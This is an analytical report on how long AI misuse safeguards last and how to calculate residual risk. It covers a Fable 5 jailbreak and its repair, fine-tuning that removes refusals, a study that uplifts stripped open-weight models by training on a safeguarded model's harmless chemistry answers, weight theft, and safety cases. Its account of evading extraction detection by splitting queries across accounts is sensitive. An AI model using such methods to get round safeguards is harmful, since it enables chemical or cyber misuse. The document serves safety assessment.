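Fable 5's safeguards needed their first public repair within days of the model's release on 9 June 2026. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The US government learned of their report and on 12 June imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It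 trained a new classifier with the government's help, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases.

Anthropic withdrew the model from every user and restored it less than three weeks later with the weakness mostly fixed. This is good evidence that a developer that keeps custody of a model can repair its safeguards.

This case is weaker evidence about how well repair works against a serious attack. The 99% applies only to one technique, not to new ones. Anthropic also considered this jailbreak minor, because several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* notes that the company had called the jailbreak "narrow" from the start. The researchers who found it wrote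 a report, whereas an attacker would have kept it quiet. The public record doesn't show how long Anthropic's monitoring would have taken to catch an attacker.

Bounties are meant to shorten that delay. Anthropic opened a bounty programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5 on HackerOne, a site that handles vulnerability reports. In October 2026 Gray Swan relaunched a public contest with $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking leading companies' models (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). A bounty makes sense only if somebody can fix the weakness, so it is much more useful for a hosted model than for a published one. Bounties are less useful as a measurement, because an assessor can't infer much from an unclaimed prize without knowing how many skilled people tried and for how long.

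Developers also have to decide which reports to deal with first. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It scores a jailbreak on four things:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different offensive tasks it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn into a working attack
- how easily other people can find or obtain it

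The total gives a level from 0 to 4, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. For the most severe jailbreaks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity.

This is a sensible way to set priorities, but it measures only marginal risk. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that lets a model discover the software flaw Log4Shell. The jailbreak would have been serious in December 2021, when the flaw was new, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore score low because other tools already provide the same capability, even though the safeguard failed.

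Weaknesses that were fixed can also return, so OpenAI tests Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing. Developers sometimes loosen safeguards on purpose, too, because strict ones annoy customers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced in August that an update had cut the number of biology questions diverted to a weaker model by about 85%. Many of these were ordinary questions about symptoms or lab results, so the change may have added little risk. But anyone who tested the biology filter in July would need to test again, because a different filter was running by September.

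Even a fast repair protects only against later requests. Anyone who has already obtained a complete set of instructions keeps them. Repair is therefore more useful against harms that need the model's help throughout, such as a long intrusion into a computer network, than against harms that need only a few good answers.

### Fine-tuning services

Some developers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can remove its refusals even when the developer screens the training data. The UK AI Security Institute lists fine-tuning services among the kinds of access that may create hard-to-mitigate weaknesses.

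The provider's classifiers and account monitoring still cover the altered copy, but the model's own refusals are gone. In the earlier example, where safety training failed against 10% of attacks and the classifier missed 10% of those, removing the refusals raises the share of successful attacks from 1% to 10%. The institute adds that some customers get access without certain safeguards, which would raise the share further.

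A developer that sells fine-tuning should therefore measure how well the outer layers of safeguards perform around a model that no longer refuses, and use that result to estimate the residual risk of the fine-tuning service. It can keep its lower estimate for the ordinary service. The developer can still repair the loss of refusals because it holds the altered model.

### Learning from a safeguarded model's answers

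A developer can also lose control of a dangerous ability while every safeguard works as intended. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) asked a hosted model thousands of harmless chemistry questions and used the answers to fine-tune open-weight models whose refusals had already been removed. The open-weight models would attempt dangerous tasks but lacked the knowledge to do them well, and the hosted model's answers supplied some of it.

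The team tested the results on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. They measured how much of the difference between the two models the training had closed:

performance gap recovered = (score after training − original score) / (hosted model's score − original score).

If the open-weight model scores 1 before training and 1.8 after it, and the hosted model scores 3 without its safeguards, the training has closed 40% of the gap.

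Training the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet closed about 39% of the gap between the two models. Training it on textbooks or on its own answers gave little improvement or made it worse, so the hosted model's answers contributed something those sources did not. Training it on answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus closed 71% of the original gap with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The release of a better hosted model therefore made the same open-weight model more dangerous.

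Kaunismaa and colleagues then tried an Anthropic demonstration system with unusually strict classifiers, which had withstood thousands of hours of attempted jailbreaks. It refused 99.92% of their original harmless questions. It answered a different set of harmless questions, and training on those answers recovered 49% of the gap, about the same as with a similar model that had no classifiers. A provider could stop this only by blocking questions that nearly everyone asks for innocent reasons.

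Safeguards reduced the effect somewhat. In a separate comparison, training on openly harmful answers recovered 51% of the gap and training on harmless ones recovered 34%, so limiting the attacker to harmless answers cut the gain by about a third. Training on answers about biology or inorganic chemistry helped much less than training on answers from the branch of chemistry closest to the dangerous tasks.

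An AI judge produced these scores by comparing written procedures that nobody carried out. The judge agreed with human experts 88% of the time on which of two answers was better. But when the team planted mistakes in good answers, the judge marked down only about half of them, and one mistake can ruin a chemical procedure. The increase in practical danger could well be smaller than the 39% and 71% figures suggest. Both figures also measure progress towards the level of an older hosted model, so they don't show that open-weight models can match the newest hosted models.

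This attack is hard to account for in a risk assessment because no safeguard fails. No classifier misses a harmful request and there is no jailbreak to patch, so a developer's records could show perfect safeguards while an attacker used its model's answers to make another model more dangerous. Once the training is finished, the attacker no longer needs the hosted model, so suspending the account does not help.

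Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting people who want advanced scientific help and checking customers' identities, though they don't expect either to be a complete solution. Developers already watch for large-scale copying. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's abilities through almost 29 million exchanges. Willison (2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic mentions measures in Fable 5 against such attempts. But most of the chemistry experiments used only about 5,000 questions, which a system that looks for millions of exchanges would probably miss, particularly if the questions were split among several accounts.

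### Theft of the weights

RAND's scale for protecting weights, which Google uses in its framework, has five levels.

| RAND security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers who make a modest or opportunistic effort |
| 3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | The highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

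A level is a claim about durability, and it is only as good as the tests behind it. It can also become outdated as attackers improve. OpenAI judges that Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown vulnerabilities and exploit them across several well-protected systems without a person directing each step, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). A criminal group with a similar model might manage what only a state could do before, so measures that once met level 3 may no longer do so. OpenAI responded in part by isolating Astra more strictly and encrypting its checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training, so that a thief who copies one also needs the key to use it.

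No theft of a leading hosted model's weights is publicly known. The closest cases are leaks by people who had been given access. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers, and within about two weeks someone had posted them for anyone to download. In January 2024 an employee of a Mistral customer leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Neither leak required breaking into the developer's systems, which suggests that each additional organisation holding the weights adds to the risk of a leak.

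The lack of known thefts is only modest evidence that the risk is low, because a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might never find out. If the thief kept the copy private, the added risk would depend on what the thief wanted to do with it. If the copy reached a public repository, the developer would be in the same position as if it had published the weights.

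## How to calculate residual risk when a safeguard can be removed

The usual scoring rule multiplies inherent risk by one minus control effectiveness, and so leaves out how long the control stays in place. A small change adds this:

R = I × (1 − e × S).

- R is the residual risk over a stated period, such as a year.
- I is the inherent risk over the same period.
- e is the safeguard's effectiveness while it is in place, meaning the share of potential harm it prevents.
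- S is the share of the period for which it is in place.

If the safeguard never fails, S is 1 and the formula reduces to the usual rule. If someone removes it on the first day and nobody can restore it, S is close to 0 and the residual risk is almost the whole inherent risk. The formula assumes that a broken safeguard prevents no harm and that potential harm is spread evenly over the period. The inputs in the worked examples are illustrative, not estimates for a real model.

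### A hosted model

Suppose that the safeguards on a hosted model stop 95% of potential harm while they work. Someone breaks them on average 30 days after each repair, and the developer takes 3 days to repair them. Each cycle then lasts 33 days, so

S = 30/33 ≈ 0.91, and R = I × (1 − 0.95 × 0.91) ≈ 0.14 × I.

The usual rule would have put the residual risk at 5% of the inherent risk instead of 14%. About two thirds of the 14% comes from the three days in each cycle when the safeguards are down, so faster repair can reduce the risk more than a better filter. Raising e from 0.95 to 0.99 lowers the residual risk to 10%, while cutting the repair time to one day lowers it to 8%.

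Engineers call S the availability of a system, and IEEE, the professional body for electrical engineers, defines it by the same ratio, working time divided by working time plus repair time. *Availability*, a short NASA guide by Adams, distinguishes versions of the measure by the delays they include. The narrowest includes only the repair itself, while "operational availability" also includes planned maintenance and logistical and administrative delays. A safeguard needs a broader measure like this because the developer has to discover a jailbreak before it can start the repair. If discovery takes a week and the repair another three days, S falls to 30/40 and the residual risk doubles to 29%. The developer can end the exposure before the repair is finished by suspending the service, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

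### Published weights

Now suppose that the developer publishes a model whose refusals also stop 95% of potential harm. The first good stripped copy appears in public after 30 days on average, with the same chance of appearing on each day (an exponential distribution), and nobody can repair the safeguard afterwards. The chance that no stripped copy has appeared by day t is exp(−t/30). Averaging this over a period of T days gives

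S = (30/T) × (1 − exp(−T/30)).

Over the first year, S is about 0.08 and the residual risk is about 92% of the inherent risk.

| Period after release | S | Residual risk as a share of inherent risk |
|---|---|---|
| First week | 0.89 | 15% |
| First 30 days | 0.63 | 40% |
| First 90 days | 0.32 | 70% |
| First year | 0.08 | 92% |
| First five years | 0.02 | 98% |

The hosted and published models have equally effective safeguards and the same average time to the first failure, so the gap between 14% and 92% comes entirely from the developer's ability to repair the hosted model. For the published model to reach 14% over its first year, its safeguard would have to last about five years on average before the first stripped copy appeared. Even an average of 30 days is probably too long for ordinary safety training, since people have stripped it from large models in under an hour.

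The formula also can't produce a residual risk above I, so for published weights, I has to describe the model after attackers have improved it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) handles this with a separate multiplier for how the developer releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access through the developer's service and can exceed 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model, fine-tune it, remove its safety layers and build it into automated tools.

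### Repairable and non-repairable safeguards

Reliability engineers use different mathematics for things they can repair and things they can't. NIST's *Repairable systems, non-repairable populations and lifetime distribution models* defines a repairable system as one that some action, even just changing a setting, can restore to satisfactory operation. In a non-repairable population, items that fail are removed permanently, so the population shrinks until every original item has failed. Engineers estimate how often a repairable system fails and how long repairs take, while for a non-repairable population they estimate how long each item lasts.

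A developer can repair safety training on its own service but cannot repair the same training on a downloaded copy. Whether the safeguard is classed as repairable therefore depends more on who controls the model than on how the developer built the safeguard.

The hosted model's 14% is a long-run average, so it would be much the same over one year or five. For a published model, the only comparable long-run figure is 100%, because S keeps falling towards zero. Any lower figure depends on the period it covers. A developer could truthfully report 40% for the first month or 92% for the first year, but neither number means much unless the developer also states the period.

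People share models whose safeguards they have removed, so S for deliberate misuse should run only until the first good copy without safeguards is public, no matter how many people still have the original on their machines. This differs from NIST's example of a non-repairable product, a car fuel pump. About 30% of the pumps fail within five years, but one driver's broken pump doesn't affect anyone else's.

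### One event that defeats every layer

Hosted models usually have several safeguards, and it is tempting to multiply their failure rates together. Suppose that safety training, an input filter and an output filter each stop 90% of attacks, and that their failures are independent. Then only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, get through. Now add a 2% chance that the weights leave the developer's systems at the start of the year and become public. The filters don't cover that copy and someone soon strips its refusals, so all three layers fail together:

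0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%.

Loss of the weights accounts for about 95% of this total. Adding a fourth layer as good as the others would lower the total only to 2.0%, while halving the chance of losing the weights would lower it to 1.1%.

Nuclear engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several components that are supposed to back each other up. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes such failures as important contributors to risk in assessments of commercial nuclear plants. Analysts usually take all the recorded failure events in a group of redundant components and calculate the fraction that disabled exactly two components at once, exactly three, and so on.

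For one type of failure in motor-driven pumps, about 1% of failure events disable two pumps together. If each pump in a pair fails one time in a hundred, independent failures would disable both about one time in 10,000. Shared causes would at least double that rate, even though they account for such a small share of failures.

Ma and colleagues can count such events because US regulators have kept a database of them for decades. The count fell from 164 in 1997–2001 to 13 in 2017–2020, and they expect the lack of data to make future estimates harder. AI developers have no comparable record of stolen weights, so the 2% in the example would have to come from expert judgment.

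An assessor who has no evidence that layers fail independently can still put an upper limit on the chance that they all fail. By a standard bound from probability theory, that chance is never higher than the failure rate of the best layer. Srivastava (2026) uses this bound in *R-BED*, a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. For three layers that each miss 10%, the upper limit is 10%, a hundred times the 0.1% expected if they failed independently.

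A developer that wants to claim less than 10% has to test the layers together. Srivastava calculates that testers would need 2,995 independent attempts without a success to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Even then, the result would cover only the kinds of attack they tried, and would not cover theft.

The chance of theft can also make a safety target impossible to meet. Anterola and colleagues consider a model about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. They estimate that keeping the extra expected harm from cyberattacks below $1 billion a year would require cutting exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, though they stress that most of their inputs are illustrative guesses. If open weights create at least as much exposure as public access, a 2% chance of the weights becoming public at the start of the year is enough to miss that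 target, however good the filters are.

### Where averages mislead

The 2.1% is an average that no single year would match. In 98 years out of 100, 0.1% of the potential harm gets through, and in the other two nearly all of it does. Srivastava asks assessors to report a "stressed loss" alongside the expected one. This is the loss in a stated scenario that is severe but plausible, with no probability attached. For the layered model, it would be the harm in a year when the weights became public on the first day. People deciding whether to release the model need both figures, because an organisation that can absorb the average loss may not survive a year like that.

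S should measure the share of attempts that meet a working safeguard, which can differ from the share of days when the safeguards work. In the hosted example, the safeguards are down on 9% of days, but people who want to misuse a model can wait for those days, and a jailbreak posted on a forum may bring in others who would not have tried otherwise. If a third of all attempts fall on those days, the residual risk is 37% of the inherent risk instead of 14%. Srivastava makes the same point about the number of attempts, which changes with the system and its controls, so an estimate holds only for the version and level of effort tested.

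The formula can also overstate risk. Someone who needs a model's help every week for six months gains little from three days without the safeguard, so the formula overstates the risk from that person.

Residual risk in a particular month can also differ widely from the long-run average. Quanterion's *Availability and Operational Readiness* (2023) gives the example of a product that runs for an average of 100 hours between failures and takes half an hour to repair, so it is available 99.5% of the time. If it fails once in its first 25 hours and the repair takes an hour, its availability over those hours is only 96%. Similarly, if one hard-to-fix jailbreak stays open for 15 days of a month, the hosted model's residual risk for that month is over half the inherent risk, even though the yearly average may still be close to 14%.

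Effectiveness also varies with the attacker's skill and budget, so the average depends on how the assessor weights different attackers. Suppose that 90% of attackers are novices, against whom the safeguards are 99% effective, and 10% are experts, against whom they are 50% effective. Weighting all attackers equally gives an average effectiveness of 94%. But if the experts would cause 60% of the harm, the average weighted by harm is 70%, and the residual risk is 30% of the inherent risk instead of 6%, not counting breaks. S also varies by attacker, because an expert may find a new jailbreak months before a novice can look one up.

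For published weights, the formula switches from full protection to none on the day a copy without the safeguard appears. In practice, protection falls more gradually, because people take time to hear about the copy and some lack the hardware to run it. The error is probably small over a year, and it shrinks as copies spread.

### From safeguard tests to a risk estimate

Developers have to estimate e from tests, and small tests leave a lot of uncertainty. Srivastava gives a hypothetical comparison in which failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 trials with a control switched off and in 1 of 80 with it on. Based on those raw rates, the control prevents about 96% of the harm. Srivastava recommends dividing the highest plausible harm rate with the control by the lowest plausible rate without it. Here that gives 0.41, so the developer could claim an effectiveness of only 59%. With that value, the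 hosted model's residual risk would be 46% of its inherent risk.

A safeguard's effectiveness also depends on who attacks it and how long they persist. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) describes early attempts by some developers and outside researchers to model this. Their models can combine data on how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards with expert estimates of how many adversaries exist, what resources they have and how much time they would spend. Modellers can then vary the inputs to see which affect residual risk most.

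Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through one such method in detail. Their example is a hypothetical developer with a hosted assistant that could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here has little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a novice would need to ask.
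2. A paid red team tries to get the requests answered. The developer records how many each tester gets answered against the time spent evading safeguards.
3. A separate team measures how long it takes to get back in after an account ban, and the developer adds this to the evasion time.
4. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they are willing to spend, and how likely they are to succeed after a given time, both without the assistant and with an unsafeguarded version of it.
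5. The developer calculates how many of these people would still succeed once evading the safeguards has slowed them down.

The yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt,

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the expected damage from a success, f(t) is the distribution of the time that attackers will spend, and p(t) is the chance of success after time t. Safeguards change only p(t), by stretching it. If an attacker needs r answers and the unsafeguarded assistant would supply them in t days, the same chance of success now takes t + E(r) days, where E(r) is the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests.

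Suppose, for illustration, that 100 people a year attempt the harm, and that three months with an unsafeguarded assistant gives a person a 5% chance of success, while less time gives none. If 20 people persist for three months, the expected number of successes is one a year. If evading the safeguards adds three months and only 4 people persist for six, the expected number falls to 0.2. The safeguards have then reduced the risk by 80%, but that reduction depends as much on how long attackers persist as on the filters. Clymer and colleagues finally subtract the risk that would exist without any assistant, so the result is a marginal risk.

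Their method also covers safeguards that fail after release. The red team keeps working, partly through a bounty programme, and the developer promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month of a warning. To check whether a month is soon enough, the researchers simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Because each attempt takes a long time, the risk rose gradually and crossed the acceptable level only after three months. They accept that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm within days, and they leave that problem open.

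The simulation assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts. A well-publicised jailbreak could change both, so three months may be optimistic.

The case also depends on the claim that the safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is deployed. Part of the evidence given for this is that nobody outside the developer seems likely to be both motivated and able to remove them. That is plainly false once the weights are public, and for a hosted model it assumes that the weights won't be stolen. The method is therefore good for estimating how effective a safeguard is while the developer has custody of the weights, but an assessor has to add the chance of losing custody separately. Clymer and colleagues limit their case to safeguards on hosted models and call their calculation a "toy model" with very uncertain inputs.

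*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes safety cases based on a model's inability to cause the harm from those based on mitigations. An inability case still holds if the model is published and its safeguards are removed, provided that testers measured the model after making the changes an attacker could make. OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss supported roughly this kind of argument.

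### Criticism of safety cases

Engineers who write safety cases in other industries have objected to the way AI researchers use them. The UK nuclear industry formally introduced the safety case in 1965, and engineers now develop one from the start of a system's design until its retirement. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) complain that AI safety cases mostly argue, at release, that tests found no serious problem. Aircraft, by comparison, are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, not merely because they don't crash in tests. They also warn of "paper safety", in which the document becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They see a similar worry in the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence.

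The criticism is only partly fair to Clymer and colleagues, who make testing after release central to their argument and describe a safety case as an ongoing process. But their case begins with a finished model. This is a serious omission for removable safeguards, because filtering the training data, which withstands fine-tuning best, has to happen before the model exists. A published model also has no end of service, so a case that covered its whole life would have to remain valid for as long as anyone kept a copy.

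The warning about paper safety applies to any formula, including R = I × (1 − e × S). An assessor can choose values of e and S that produce an acceptable answer, and reporting it to two decimal places will make it look measured. Srivastava concedes that a record could satisfy every rule in *R-BED* and still describe an unsafe system if the tests were poor, and nobody has yet shown that the method improves decisions.

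### What a residual-risk statement has to specify

A percentage is usable when the developer states the conditions under which it holds. The table gives possible conditions for the two worked examples.

| Condition | Hosted model | Published model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Novices who use public jailbreaks; experts need a separate figure | Anyone who can download a stripped copy |
| Budget | Up to $30,000 and six months of effort | For removal, the budget of the best-equipped person likely to share a copy; for use, the cost of running the model |
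| Period | One year from the date of the tests | The first year, with a second figure for later years |
| Custody | The developer holds the weights and runs the service | Nobody can repair or withdraw the copies |
| Residual risk | 14% of inherent risk, and close to 100% if the weights become public | 92% of inherent risk in the first year, and close to 100% afterwards |
| Events that void the figure | A universal jailbreak that stays open for more than three days; a new fine-tuning service; looser filters; theft | A stripped copy that appears early; a cheaper way to run the model; new training that makes it more capable |

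For a published model, the budget needs two entries, one for the person who removes the safeguard and one for the person who misuses the model, because they are usually different people.

Srivastava suggests a useful way to track the period and the voiding events. For each piece of evidence, the developer records the exact configuration tested, a review date, and the components on which the result depends. When a component changes, the developer needs to review only the evidence that depends on it. A developer that replaces its output filter, for example, would have to repeat the jailbreak tests but could keep its assessment of weight security. Approval to run the system can last no longer than the evidence supporting it. If the evidence is too thin for an upper bound on the residual risk, the developer records that it has no estimate, so that nobody mistakes a blank entry for zero risk.

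Outsiders would also need access to the inputs to the calculation. Anterola and colleagues list what an auditor would have to measure for a hosted model, including how often identity checks accept the wrong people, how often users get past monitoring, how easily criminals take over legitimate accounts, and whether people can get access through someone else. Developers publish little of this information.

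A developer that publishes a model's weights can't repair its safeguards after a voiding event. Before the release, it therefore needs to calculate what the residual risk would be after each such event and decide whether it would still accept that risk.
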